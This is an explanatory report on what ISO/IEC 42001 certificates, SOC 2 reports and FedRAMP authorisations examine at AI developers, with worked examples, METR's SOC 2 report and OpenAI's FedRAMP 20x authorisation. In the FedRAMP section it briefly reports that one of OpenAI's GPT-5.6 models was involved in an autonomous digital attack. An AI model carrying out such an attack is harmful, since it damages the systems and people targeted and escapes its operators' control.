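Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. With an eight-hour day, five days for a producer with ten people comes to four hours per person, while thirteen days for 175 people comes to about 36 minutes each. Auditors don't divide their time that way, and one well-run process can serve many people, but the audit of a larger company still has to rely more heavily on sampling. Sensiba's table stops at 175 people, and the largest developers employ thousands, so it doesn't show how long their audits would take. Still, its figures are in days, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that auditors spent months inside a company.

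### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A close reading of the standard found no capability threshold, no named test that a model must pass and no maximum level of risk. The passages that come closest leave the organisation to set the number. For example, the guidance on monitoring mentions the F1 score (a measure that combines two kinds of classification error) as a metric that an organisation might choose, but doesn't specify what score a system should reach.

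If a statute banned a certain use of AI, a certified company would have to take the ban into account, because its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. The auditor would check whether the management system can keep the company within the law. But a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a management-system audit is not a legal compliance audit, so a certificate doesn't establish that the company obeyed the statute.

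Otherwise, the company defines the scope, writes the risk criteria and accepts the remaining risk. According to ISO/IEC 42006, stage 2 is meant to evaluate whether the company has put the management system into effect and to confirm that it "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The standard defines even effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the results it planned. Microsoft's description of its Copilot certificate fits this reading, since it tells customers that the certification gives them additional assurance about how Microsoft applies its own rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard.

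Anthropic similarly lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of the framework that its certificate validates. The standard requires only that a company define its tests and the criteria for using them. Anthropic's testing may well be rigorous, but a reader can't infer that from the certificate alone.

The auditor has some power over these choices. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If a developer certified only its chatbot service and left out the team that trains the model, the auditor could object that training is a significant process. At the least, the developer would have to cover its dependence on that team in its risk assessment. The certifier must also ensure that the company has identified the controls it needs based on that assessment.

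### Two developers, one model

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, build a model together and each plans to release it. In their tests, the model gives usable help with 3% of requests to break into an office network. Both companies score a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, each rated from one to five. Both rate this risk three for likelihood and four for severity, for a score of 12.

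Alder's written criteria allow a risk score of up to 14 if a vice-president signs for it. The vice-president signs, and Alder releases the model. Birch's limit is 9, so it holds the model back and adds a filter that blocks many of the harmful answers. It then tests again, lowers the likelihood rating to two and releases the model with a score of 8.

| What the auditor checks | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
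| Are there written risk criteria? | Yes, the limit is 14 | Yes, the limit is 9 |
| Did staff assess the risk as the procedure requires? | Yes, they scored it 12 | Yes, they scored it 12, then 8 |
| Does the decision follow from the criteria? | Yes, 12 is within the limit | Yes, Birch waited until the score was within the limit |
| Did a designated manager accept the remaining risk? | Yes, on file | Yes, on file |

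Both could be certified. Alder's users can get help with a break-in that Birch judged too dangerous to offer, but the auditor can't record a nonconformity because no requirement forbids this. The result would be the same if Alder's limit were 20.

A limit of 25, the highest possible score, might not pass, because Alder would be accepting every risk and clause 6 requires criteria that help distinguish acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A limit of 24 would technically meet the clause, but an auditor could still question whether it was compatible with Alder's AI policy, especially if Alder had promised there to put safety first.

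The auditor has more room to challenge the scoring. If Alder had rated the likelihood as one despite the 3% test result, a competent auditor could ask how the method gave a valid answer. It would also be a problem if Alder had scored similar risks much higher the month before. An auditor's knowledge of AI matters most here, because someone who doesn't understand the test can't tell that the score is wrong.

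More obvious failures would also put the certificate at risk. Alder might have no written risk criteria, or might have released the model before the vice-president signed. Its impact assessment might ignore foreseeable misuse, or its statement of applicability might leave out controls without giving a reason. The auditor would have to classify each failure as major or minor. A single late signature probably wouldn't stop certification once Alder had a plan to prevent another. If Alder had no risk criteria, the certifier would have to withhold the certificate until it had verified that Alder had fixed the problem.

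The outcome is less clear if Alder had started with a limit of 9, seen the score of 12 and raised the limit to 14. The standard requires the company to maintain its criteria and to plan changes to its management system, but it doesn't prohibit looser criteria. If Alder recorded the change, gave a reason and got the right approval, it could probably keep its certificate. If it changed the number quietly, an auditor who compared the two versions would have good grounds to report a nonconformity.

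### Why the standard leaves the limits open

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition lists health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy as example sectors. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommender could kill people in a system that reads X-rays. No single limit would suit both, and setting one for every use would be impractical, so the standard leaves each organisation to set its own. This also keeps the standard from going out of date whenever the technology changes.

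That is a good argument for a general standard, which works best when a more specific standard supplies the missing limits. Annex D encourages organisations to combine ISO/IEC 42001 with standards for their own sector, such as ISO 13485 for medical devices and ISO 22000 for food, but it names none for developers of general-purpose AI models. Such a developer can fill the gap with its own safety framework, but it then again sets the limits itself.

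A second defence of the standard is that written procedures make omissions visible. Alder's managers might otherwise have released the model after a short conversation, but because of the standard there is a file showing the 3% result, the score, the limit and the name of the person who accepted the risk. An employee who disagrees has something specific to challenge, and an investigator can later find out who knew what. A company that has to write "we accept this" next to a serious risk may also think harder about it.

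But few people outside the company and its auditors see the file, and the certificate would look much the same for Alder and Birch. The standard requires a company to make its list of necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", and the company has a large say in what is appropriate. A hospital administrator choosing between the two chatbots could ask each developer for its statement of applicability, which would show the controls each one uses, but not necessarily that one accepts risks up to 14 and the other only up to 9. To learn that, the administrator would also have to ask for the risk criteria.

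## What does a SOC 2 report examine?

For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines whether a company's safeguards are good enough to keep the promises it has made to customers about security and, if the company chooses, other matters such as privacy. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company makes many of the important choices, including which system the accountant will examine, which categories to include and how to word its promises. But a SOC 2 report gives customers much more detail than an ISO certificate. It describes the system and lists its controls, and a Type 2 report also gives the result of each test of those controls.

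OpenAI and Anthropic keep their current reports confidential, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, has put its own online. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* covers the platform its staff use to test AI models. METR is far smaller than the big developers, with about 30 staff, but its accountant used the same AICPA criteria that apply to them.

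### The parts of a report

A SOC 2 report opens with the accountant's opinion. METR's accountant, the Florida firm Insight Assurance, concluded that METR followed AICPA's rules in describing its platform and that the controls were suitably designed to give reasonable assurance that METR would keep its security commitments. The conclusion about the controls holds only if they worked and if METR's cloud provider, AWS, met its own responsibilities. Insight Assurance did not test whether the controls worked, because this is a Type 1 report.

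The next section is management's assertion, a single page in which METR's managers make the same two claims "to the best of our knowledge and belief". The assertion makes them responsible for the description and the controls.

The system description covers the infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures behind the service. METR writes, for example, that it installs critical security patches within three days of identifying them and removes a departing employee's access within three days. The description also defines the system boundary, which includes the platform's data stores, software-release pipeline and alerts. It excludes developers' sandboxes (isolated areas for trying out code), non-production accounts and anything that supports the service only indirectly.

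The last part lists the criteria and the controls the company matches to each. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also lists the tests of those controls and their results. *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor's Report* (2024), which the software company Iterative posted online, has a part headed "Tests of Operating Effectiveness and Results of Tests". METR's report has no equivalent part.

A SOC 2 report can be signed months after the date it covers. Insight Assurance assessed METR's controls as of 1 August 2025 but signed the report on 16 December. By then METR had moved its main work from an older tool, Vivaria, to a newer one, Inspect Action. METR discloses the change in the description and adds that no significant incidents had occurred since August.

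### How promises become the yardstick

Accountants call a company's promises to its customers "service commitments". METR lists six groups of security commitments, including giving access only to people who need it, encrypting customer data and running regular penetration tests, in which security experts try to break in. METR's managers are supposed to work out what could stop METR from keeping these commitments and choose controls to prevent it. The accountant then judges whether the controls meet AICPA's criteria and give reasonable assurance that METR will keep its commitments.

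Large developers make many of their promises in contracts. In the security terms of its agreement with business customers, OpenAI (2024) promises a penetration test of its services at least once a year. An accountant can easily check this by asking for the test report. It also promises to fix whatever the tests uncover "as soon as possible on a timetable commensurate with the associated risk". If a flaw stayed open for two months, OpenAI could argue that the delay was reasonable. METR's three-day deadline for critical patches leaves much less room for argument, so METR could fail an accountant's test that a company with vaguer wording would pass.

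Companies therefore have a reason to promise little. The criteria limit this, since even a company that promised nothing about departing employees would have to show that it removes their access. Large customers can also insist on firmer terms.

A reader with the full report can compare the promises with the controls. METR commits to regular penetration tests, but none of the controls it lists mentions one. The closest control is continuous vulnerability scanning, an automated search for known weaknesses. METR also writes in the description that it consults security firms. It may well run penetration tests, and Insight Assurance evidently considered the controls sufficient, but a partner that sends METR sensitive data might want to ask about the tests.

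### The trust services criteria

AICPA sorts its criteria into five categories:

| Category | What the accountant asks |
|---|---|
| Security | Does the company protect its systems and data against unauthorised access and damage? |
| Availability | Can customers use the service when the company has said they can? |
| Processing integrity | Is the system's processing complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised? |
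| Confidentiality | Does the company protect information that it has agreed to keep confidential? |
| Privacy | Does the company handle personal information as it has said it will? |

Security has 33 criteria in nine groups. The examples below come from METR's report.

| Group | Number of criteria | One of METR's controls |
|---|---|---|
| CC1 Control environment | 5 | Background checks on new employees |
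| CC2 Communication and information | 3 | Security training within 30 days of hire and every year |
| CC3 Risk assessment | 4 | A yearly risk assessment that considers fraud |
| CC4 Monitoring activities | 2 | A yearly self-assessment of controls |
| CC5 Control activities | 3 | A yearly review of security policies |
| CC6 Logical and physical access | 8 | Quarterly reviews of who has access |
| CC7 System operations | 5 | Intrusion detection on the network |
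| CC8 Change management | 1 | Approval before a change goes live |
| CC9 Risk mitigation | 2 | Cybersecurity insurance |

The first five groups contain 17 criteria, each of which matches a principle from COSO, a general framework for internal control in companies. Just over half of the security criteria therefore concern matters such as ethics, board oversight and accountability, which are as relevant to a bank as to an AI developer.

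Criterion CC6.3 requires the company to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, and to consider giving each person no more access than the job requires. METR matches four controls to it: quarterly access reviews, a written access policy, a checklist for departing employees and access based on job role. To test the checklist for a Type 2 report, an accountant could pick names from a list of everyone who left during the year and compare each person's last day with the date METR closed their accounts.

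Criterion CC8.1 covers changes to software, infrastructure, data and procedures. METR requires staff to document, test and review each change to its software or infrastructure and get it approved before it goes live. According to the description, the approver can't be the person who made the change. The earlier sampling example used this control.

For CC6.4, which covers physical access to places such as data centres, METR lists no control at all. It explains that AWS is responsible.

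The list has 144 entries but only about 65 different controls, because many are repeated. Vulnerability scanning, for example, appears under eight criteria. This is legitimate, since one control can serve several purposes, but buyers shouldn't treat the length of a list as a measure of security. If the scans stopped working, METR would have a problem with all eight criteria at once.

Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", characteristics that a good set of controls would usually have. The accounting firm Baker Tilly explains in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that a company's controls don't have to address every one. The company and its accountant decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. But when AICPA revised the points of focus and other guidance in 2022, EY warned companies in *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria*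 (2022) that they might need to change their controls and disclosures.

### AI in the criteria

The criteria date from 2017, and the 33 for security don't mention AI. Neither do the controls that METR matches to them, although the platform exists to test AI models. General controls can still protect a model. If METR encrypts its data stores, it also encrypts any test results they contain. But the criteria don't specifically require an accountant to check whether someone has tampered with training data or could talk a chatbot into revealing another customer's files.

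AICPA is trying to change this. In October 2026 it published draft criteria with new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), training data management and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The draft would also merge overlapping criteria, which might reduce the kind of repetition seen in METR's list. In November, AICPA asked for comments on a second draft, about how companies describe their systems (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

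Comments on the October draft close on 15 January 2027. If AICPA approves it, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Most buyers will therefore not see them in use until 2028 or later. The AI material Umesh describes consists of points of focus. If these keep their present status, a company could pass without addressing each one, as long as its accountant agrees that it meets the criterion in another way.

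Accountants already have some room to consider AI under the current criteria. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a training session, lists data quality, model reliability, bias and the competence of the audit team among the matters to consider when a company uses AI to deliver its service. AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have also launched a separate certification that reviews the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

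### Exceptions and opinions

If an accountant testing a control for a Type 2 report finds that it didn't work as described, the accountant records an exception in the report. Suppose a company promises to close a departing employee's accounts within three days. The accountant checks 25 people who left and finds that two kept their accounts for ten days. The accountant records the two cases, and management can respond, for example by noting that neither person logged in after leaving.

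The accountant then decides whether the company still met the criterion. If the company had collected both people's laptops on their last day, and nobody could log in without one, the late closures might not matter much. The accountant could then issue an unqualified, or clean, opinion. A report with an unqualified opinion can therefore still list exceptions.

If the exceptions meant that the company failed a criterion, the accountant would issue a qualified opinion. This roughly means that the controls were effective except in one respect, which the accountant describes. If the problems are both serious and widespread, the accountant issues an adverse opinion, which means that the company's claims are not fairly stated overall. An accountant who can't get enough evidence to decide may disclaim an opinion.

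METR received an unqualified opinion. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention which kind they received in their public statements about SOC 2. Their opinions were probably unqualified too, since companies tend to advertise reports that went well, but an unqualified opinion alone doesn't show how many exceptions the accountants found.

A customer who knows the answer may not be free to share it. Salesforce, a business software company, provides OpenAI's report for the first half of 2025 through its compliance site. The terms attached to OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* let readers use it only to evaluate OpenAI's services for their own company. They may show it to colleagues who need it and have signed confidentiality agreements, but to outsiders only if OpenAI consents or the law requires it. The hospital administrator could read about an exception and decide not to buy, but couldn't tell another hospital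 about it without OpenAI's consent.

Readers also have to consider how carefully the accountant worked. The *Journal of Accountancy* reports that CPAs are worried about a push for high-volume SOC work, sold as "fast and easy", that may reduce quality and objectivity. It also describes concerns about conflicts of interest and audit evidence involving firms that sell SOC software, which helps companies collect evidence for their accountants. METR lists one such product, Vanta, among its tools.

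Some of the wording in METR's report looks like it came from a template. One sentence refers to controls "throughout the period August 1, 2025", although a Type 1 report covers a single date. Another control is to notify customers of critical changes on a website, which is odd for a platform that only METR operates. None of this shows that a control is missing or that Insight Assurance did poor work. Standard wording saves time, and the system description contains many details specific to METR, which tell a reader more than the standard list of controls does.

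### SOC 3, the public version

A company that wants to publish more than a compliance badge can commission a SOC 3 report, which it can give to anyone. The accountant does much the same work as for a Type 2 SOC 2 report and gives an opinion on whether the controls were effective over a period. The report normally contains the opinion, management's assertion and a short account of the system's boundary and main commitments. It omits the detailed list of controls, the tests and their results.

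It is unclear whether OpenAI has a SOC 3 report. In June 2026, stackposture recorded that visitors could download one from OpenAI's trust portal, but OpenAI's announcements there mention SOC 2 reports and an ISO certificate, but no SOC 3 report. If one exists, it would probably be the best public description of what OpenAI's accountants examine.

### What the current reports cover

Under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), a company can apply the criteria to the whole organisation or to part of it, such as a subsidiary or division. A reader therefore can't tell from the company's name how much of the company a SOC 2 report covers.

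OpenAI's SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026 covers the security, availability, confidentiality and privacy categories. OpenAI refers readers to its product compliance table for the products in scope. There it marks six products as in scope for SOC 2 and both of the listed ISO standards: ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT for Education, ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers, the API Platform and Codex.

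The other two business products, ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence (a service for running voice and chat agents), are each in scope for only two of the three programmes. SOC 2 is very likely one of the two for ChatGPT Business, because the 2025 report covered the product under its old name, ChatGPT Team. Buyers of either product should check that the SOC 2 report covers it before relying on the report. A tick in the table doesn't show how much of the year the accountant observed. A product launched in spring 2026 would have had only a few months of records to test.

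The category OpenAI left out is processing integrity, which concerns accuracy. A report that included it would not necessarily cover wrong answers from a chatbot. The accountant would measure accuracy against OpenAI's own commitments, and a developer that warns customers to check its model's answers has not promised that they will be right.

There is less public information about Anthropic's report, and the company's help site does not give the period, the categories or the accountant's name. The best public clue to which systems the report covers is a product description from the Texas Department of Information Resources, which Anthropic probably supplied. It describes a "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment" that runs the API and Claude for Enterprise, which customers can use on the web, on the desktop or from the command line.

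"Production environment" usually means the systems that serve customers, not those staff use for development and testing. The phrase suggests that Anthropic's accountant examined the live service, but doesn't specify exactly which systems that included.

### Training clusters, research systems and unreleased models

The computer clusters on which a frontier developer trains models, the systems its researchers use, and its unreleased models are among its most sensitive assets, but they are not products. None of them are mentioned in OpenAI's product table, its announcements of SOC 2 reports, Anthropic's list of credentials, or the Texas description.

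The product table tells buyers which products are in scope, so the absence of a training cluster doesn't prove that the accountants left it out. The confidential system description could include one, or it could explicitly exclude research systems, as METR's description excludes developers' sandboxes.

A SOC 2 examination seems more likely to exclude training clusters, though, because it centres on a service and the promises that go with it, and customers do not use a training cluster. OpenAI tells customers in its security terms that it keeps production and non-production environments separate. This separation is good practice, and it also gives an accountant a natural boundary for the examination.

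The boundary may even include one copy of a model and exclude another. A model consists largely of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. To serve customers, a developer has to load the weights onto production computers, where the controls in the SOC 2 report should help protect them. Another copy may remain on the training cluster. If that cluster is outside the boundary, a customer can't tell from the report how well the developer protects that copy. Before a model is released, all copies of its weights might be outside the boundary.

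Information about an unreleased model can also fall inside another organisation's boundary. METR's category for sensitive data from collaborators includes the performance, identity and existence of unreleased models. Its employees must take confidentiality training, and it says it has used methods such as short retention periods and code names to protect this data. More public information is therefore available about how METR protects news of a developer's unreleased model than about whether the developer's own SOC 2 report covers that model.

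### When company-wide controls reach further

An accountant who examines only the service sold to customers may still test controls that apply to the rest of the company. Suppose an OpenAI researcher and an engineer on the API team log in through the same identity provider, the system that checks who an employee is. To assess the API, the accountant checks the provider's settings and finds that everyone must give a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. That requirement also protects any research system that relies on the same login.

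OpenAI's security terms, dated November 2024, show how much the scope of such controls can vary. The terms are promises to customers, not a list of what the accountant tested, but the accountant probably examined similar controls.

| Measure | Who or what it covers | Does it reach research? |
|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity at login | Anyone using OpenAI's identity provider | Yes, for systems that use that login |
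| Disk encryption and device management | All corporate workstations | Yes, for researchers' laptops |
| Badge and PIN, or biometrics, at the door | All OpenAI facilities | Yes, for OpenAI's own buildings |
| Background checks | Staff with access to customer data or who support the services | Not necessarily |
| Access limited to those who need it | The environment that runs the services | Not necessarily |

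Even the measures that cover research systems have limits. The shared login's settings don't protect a training cluster if researchers can also enter it with a separate key that bypasses the login. An accountant would normally have no reason to look for such a key on a system outside the report's boundary. Many controls also apply only to systems inside the boundary. METR, for example, promises quarterly access reviews for "in-scope system components". If a developer used the same wording, an accountant could confirm that every required review took place while a former researcher still had access to a training cluster outside the boundary.

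A customer with access to the full report can check which staff and systems the controls cover. The system description should show the system's boundary, and the wording of each control often shows whether it applies to "all employees" or only to the systems in scope. If the report is unclear, the customer can ask the developer whether research staff use the same login and whether the accountant's samples included any of them.

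## What does a FedRAMP authorisation examine?

For a FedRAMP authorisation, assessors examine whether a cloud service protects the government data that agencies put into it. With an AI service, they check things like logins, encryption, logs and software updates, but not whether the model's answers are accurate or safe. A provider can take the traditional route, which involves documenting up to about 400 controls, or a newer one called 20x, which OpenAI took. Under 20x, the provider shows that it meets about 60 broader goals, using automated checks where it can.

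### Purpose and levels

In 2011 the Obama administration told agencies to use cloud services whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective option existed. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, the government set up FedRAMP to "do once, use many times", so that agencies could reuse one review.

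The depth of the review depends on how much harm a security failure could do. The federal standard FIPS 199 covers the loss of confidentiality (someone reads data they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and availability (people can't get it when they need it).

| Level | Expected harm | Nearest class since June 2026 | Controls, traditional route | Indicators, 20x pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
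| Low | Limited | B | 156 | 56 |
| Moderate | Serious | C | 323 | 61 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | D | 410 | None yet |

The control counts come from the lists FedRAMP issued in 2023. Older figures still circulate, such as the 421 controls the Cloud Security Alliance gives for High. Levels and classes correspond only approximately, since a class reflects the depth of the information supplied. Schellman warns that a Class B system can be more secure than a Class D one.

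"Catastrophic" has a narrower meaning here than in AI safety. It describes the harm that a loss of data or service could do to an agency's operations and assets or to individuals, for example if criminals obtained the names of police informants. The level depends on the data, so the same AI model could run in a Low service for drafting press releases and a High service for law enforcement records.

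### The traditional route

The controls on the traditional route come from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards. One control, AC-2, covers how user accounts are managed. The provider writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control for its level, and an independent assessor tests whether it does. An agency that wants the service acts as its sponsor, reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP then reviews the file so that other agencies can reuse it. The provider then keeps scanning for weaknesses and reporting what it finds, which is known as continuous monitoring.

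Providers often spent years completing paperwork, finding a sponsor and waiting for a review, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). Platform28's *FedRAMP 20x complete guide*, written by a vendor, gives rough estimates of 12 to 24 months and $500,000 to more than $2 million for the traditional route, and $145,000 to $360,000 for 20x. In July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that its own review typically took under five weeks.

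Finding a sponsor could depend on luck. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*, OpenAI had approached the US Agency for International Development, its first enterprise customer, for help with the process, but the Trump administration largely closed the agency in early 2025. FedRAMP will take no new applications for the traditional route after 11 June 2027.

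### How the 20x route works

The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, announced 20x in March 2025. The name refers to the aim of making authorisation 20 times faster. Under 20x, a provider doesn't need a sponsor, because FedRAMP reviews the service directly and its director signs the authorisation. The steps below follow the rules of the second pilot phase, which OpenAI went through. That phase ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP's recap (2026).

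The provider starts by drawing the system boundary. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025), the boundary must include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Everything else stays out, including apps an agency installs on its own devices. FedRAMP wants a tight boundary. The first version of the rule, FedRAMP's *20x Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025), listed a boundary with "the minimum number of components" as an expected outcome, to make assessment easier.

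For an AI developer, the computers that answer government users' prompts clearly fall inside the boundary. A training cluster probably falls outside, as with SOC 2. The cluster arguably affects confidentiality, because a saboteur who tampered with a model during training could make it leak data later. But the provider initially draws the boundary, and a larger one means more work.

Next, the provider addresses the Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025) includes these three:

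- "Log and monitor modifications to the cloud service offering."
- "Use cryptographic methods to validate the integrity of machine-based information resources."
- "Persistently review executive support for achieving the organization's security objectives."

To meet the second, a provider might compute a digital fingerprint of each important file and raise an alarm if it changes. The same check could protect the file holding a model's weights. A single indicator can correspond to several older controls. The one on phishing-resistant logins maps to eight entries in the NIST catalogue, so the drop from 323 controls to 61 indicators overstates how much FedRAMP has cut.

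The provider writes its own goal for each indicator, with clear criteria for passing and failing. The current version of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* guidance is "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects and usually sets no numbers. *Time for a Change*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also says that providers now largely define and justify their own security methods. This resembles ISO/IEC 42001, under which a company chooses its own risk limits, except that under FedRAMP agencies can see the goals and results. FedRAMP hopes that providers will compete to show agencies better measurements, but this depends on agencies reading and comparing the files.

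The provider then sets up automated checks and runs them at least every three days for a Moderate authorisation, or every seven for a Low one. The provider must treat any failed check as a vulnerability and deal with it. Automated checks can cover more than an auditor's sample. In the earlier example, the auditor looked at 25 of 5,000 software changes, whereas a script could check all 5,000 for an approval.

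### What assessors still check by hand

Software can't easily measure whether executives support security or whether staff learned anything from their training, so people have to check such things at least once every three months. The assessor then judges whether the human and automated checks work.

FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* lists seven sets of questions for assessors. One set covers whether an automated check will fail when the service misses its target, and whether anyone has tested this. Suppose a script is meant to confirm that every administrator uses a hardware key, but it reads an out-of-date list. It could report success every three days for a year while a new administrator logs in with only a password. An assessor who compared the list with the live accounts would find the mistake.

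Under FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* (2025), assessors may not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produces it. They should question the provider's engineers and test the answers with their own research. They must not give an overall recommendation, because FedRAMP makes that decision.

The pilot relaxed some rules on assessors' independence. It waived the two-year wait for firms that had advised the provider, and let assessors use tools they had developed. FedRAMP told providers to think of the assessor as "a helping hand". The permanent rules in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tell assessors to examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate. Unlike the ISO rules, they also let assessors give advice, unless it is likely to compromise their objectivity.

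### OpenAI's authorisation

In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to move AI chatbots up the queue. GSA (2025) presented the change as part of the White House's plan to speed up the use of AI in government. To qualify under the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published, a service had to:

- offer features for large organisations, including single sign-on, automated account management, role-based access and real-time analytics
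- keep customers' data separate, so that model information from training on a customer's data would not leave that customer's environment without permission
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the council
- be available through GSA's main purchasing programme
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

None of these criteria concerns how the model behaves. The second comes closest, as it limits where information learned from customers can go. The 61 indicators don't cover the content of a model's answers either.

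ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list, and OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorisation by early November 2025. The FedRAMP Marketplace lists the service as certified from 9 January 2026. That is probably the date of the Low authorisation, because FedRAMP did not grant the first authorisations from the second pilot phase until 6 March. If so, OpenAI needed almost five months from the start of the priority scheme, well over the two-month target but much less than the traditional route reportedly takes.

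On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorisation for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform. The authorised products are separate government versions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, programmers must send their requests to a dedicated government address, and ChatGPT searches a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. All of the flagship GPT models are available, but OpenAI's specialised image and speech models are not yet.

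It isn't clear who assessed these products. FedRAMP let prioritised AI companies request a complete assessment from FedRAMP itself instead of hiring a firm. In its announcement, OpenAI thanked FedRAMP for its "close collaboration" but didn't name an assessor. An assessment by FedRAMP would avoid the usual conflict of interest, in which a company pays its own assessor, but it would create another. FedRAMP also promised these companies extra help before they applied and, once they were authorised, help in encouraging agencies to adopt their services, so the same small office could have helped OpenAI prepare, then assessed, approved and promoted its products.

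OpenAI's authorisation also dates from a pilot whose rules were unfinished. For several requirements, including those on the boundary and the indicators, participants needed to show "significant progress" before applying, so an agency should check OpenAI's file for what remained to be done. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) still lists OpenAI among the pilot Class C holders in November, and lists Google's Gemini for Government as holding a pilot Class B. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, was the first company to earn Class C under the full rules.

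### Is the model itself authorised?

OpenAI's FedRAMP authorisation belongs to its cloud service, and the company can change the model inside that service. When its GPT-5.6 models came out, OpenAI made them available to agencies under its existing authorisation. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, notes that this happened weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. OpenAI says it expands the supported features through FedRAMP's process for notifying agencies of significant changes. That process informs agencies of a change but doesn't test what a new model can do.

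The clearest explanation is in an Anthropic help article on whether Claude models are themselves authorised, which states that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that "AI models are software components, not cloud services". Anthropic's *Claude for government* repeats the statement. Federal agencies that need an authorised service currently get Claude through other companies' authorised environments, while Anthropic is seeking a 20x Moderate authorisation for Claude Enterprise.

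Anthropic has a commercial interest in this reading, since it lets the company offer new models without a separate authorisation for each, but the reading fits FedRAMP's rules. Assessors can still ask about the model, because a model that processes an agency's documents is part of the system that handles federal data. They can ask who is able to replace it, whether the provider logs the change and whether one agency's data could reach another agency.

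Suppose a caseworker asks an authorised chatbot to summarise a disability claim. The chatbot leaves out a medical report, and the agency wrongly refuses the claim. No outsider has read the file, nobody has altered it and the service was available throughout, so nothing has gone wrong in FedRAMP's terms. If the chatbot had permission to edit the file and deleted the report, that would have been a loss of integrity, and an assessor could properly examine the limits on what the chatbot's account could do.

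### Does faster mean less rigorous?

Officials and vendors argue that 20x is both faster and better. Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's deputy administrator, said that it shortened the timeline from months to a few weeks and gave "a deeper understanding" of companies' security choices. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't had to choose between speed and rigour. Hemant Baidwan, the security chief of Knox Systems, argues in *Compliance theater is over* (2026) that only an authorisation built on modern automation will withstand attacks that move at machine speed. He advises companies to release critical fixes within two to four days.

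All three have something to gain from the programme's success, but they have a point about timing. A file that was accurate in January may be wrong by June, and a check that runs every three days can catch the change. FedRAMP also disputes that it rushed, pointing out in November 2026 that more than 17 months had passed between the announcement of 20x and the first Class A certification.

The most detailed evidence about review quality comes from the traditional route. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department had approved GCC High in early 2020 after an outside assessment, and it then went to FedRAMP for what should have been a final check. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They started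 with the email service, Exchange Online, and never got the detail they wanted.

By October 2023 the reviewers had spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, and FedRAMP ended the review. A new director restarted it in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because several agencies already depended on it. It attached conditions and a warning about unknown risks.

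A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted that they couldn't get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any concerns they were unwilling to put in official reports. Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Microsoft says that it provided "comprehensive documentation" and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. GSA didn't answer questions about GCC High, but says that professional auditors have no inherent conflict of interest when the companies they assess pay them, and that FedRAMP has since made significant reforms.

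The case doesn't show that reviews under 20x are poor. GCC High is a sprawling product built partly on decades-old code, and under 20x the reviewers could have asked for working checks instead of diagrams. 20x also removes the sponsor, whose reputation was at stake in this case. But agencies can still come to depend on a service before FedRAMP has finished reviewing it, and a provider can still mislead an assessor with a staged demonstration, which a ban on screenshots does little to prevent. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee, accusing her of telling colleagues to hide the true state of a cloud platform during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

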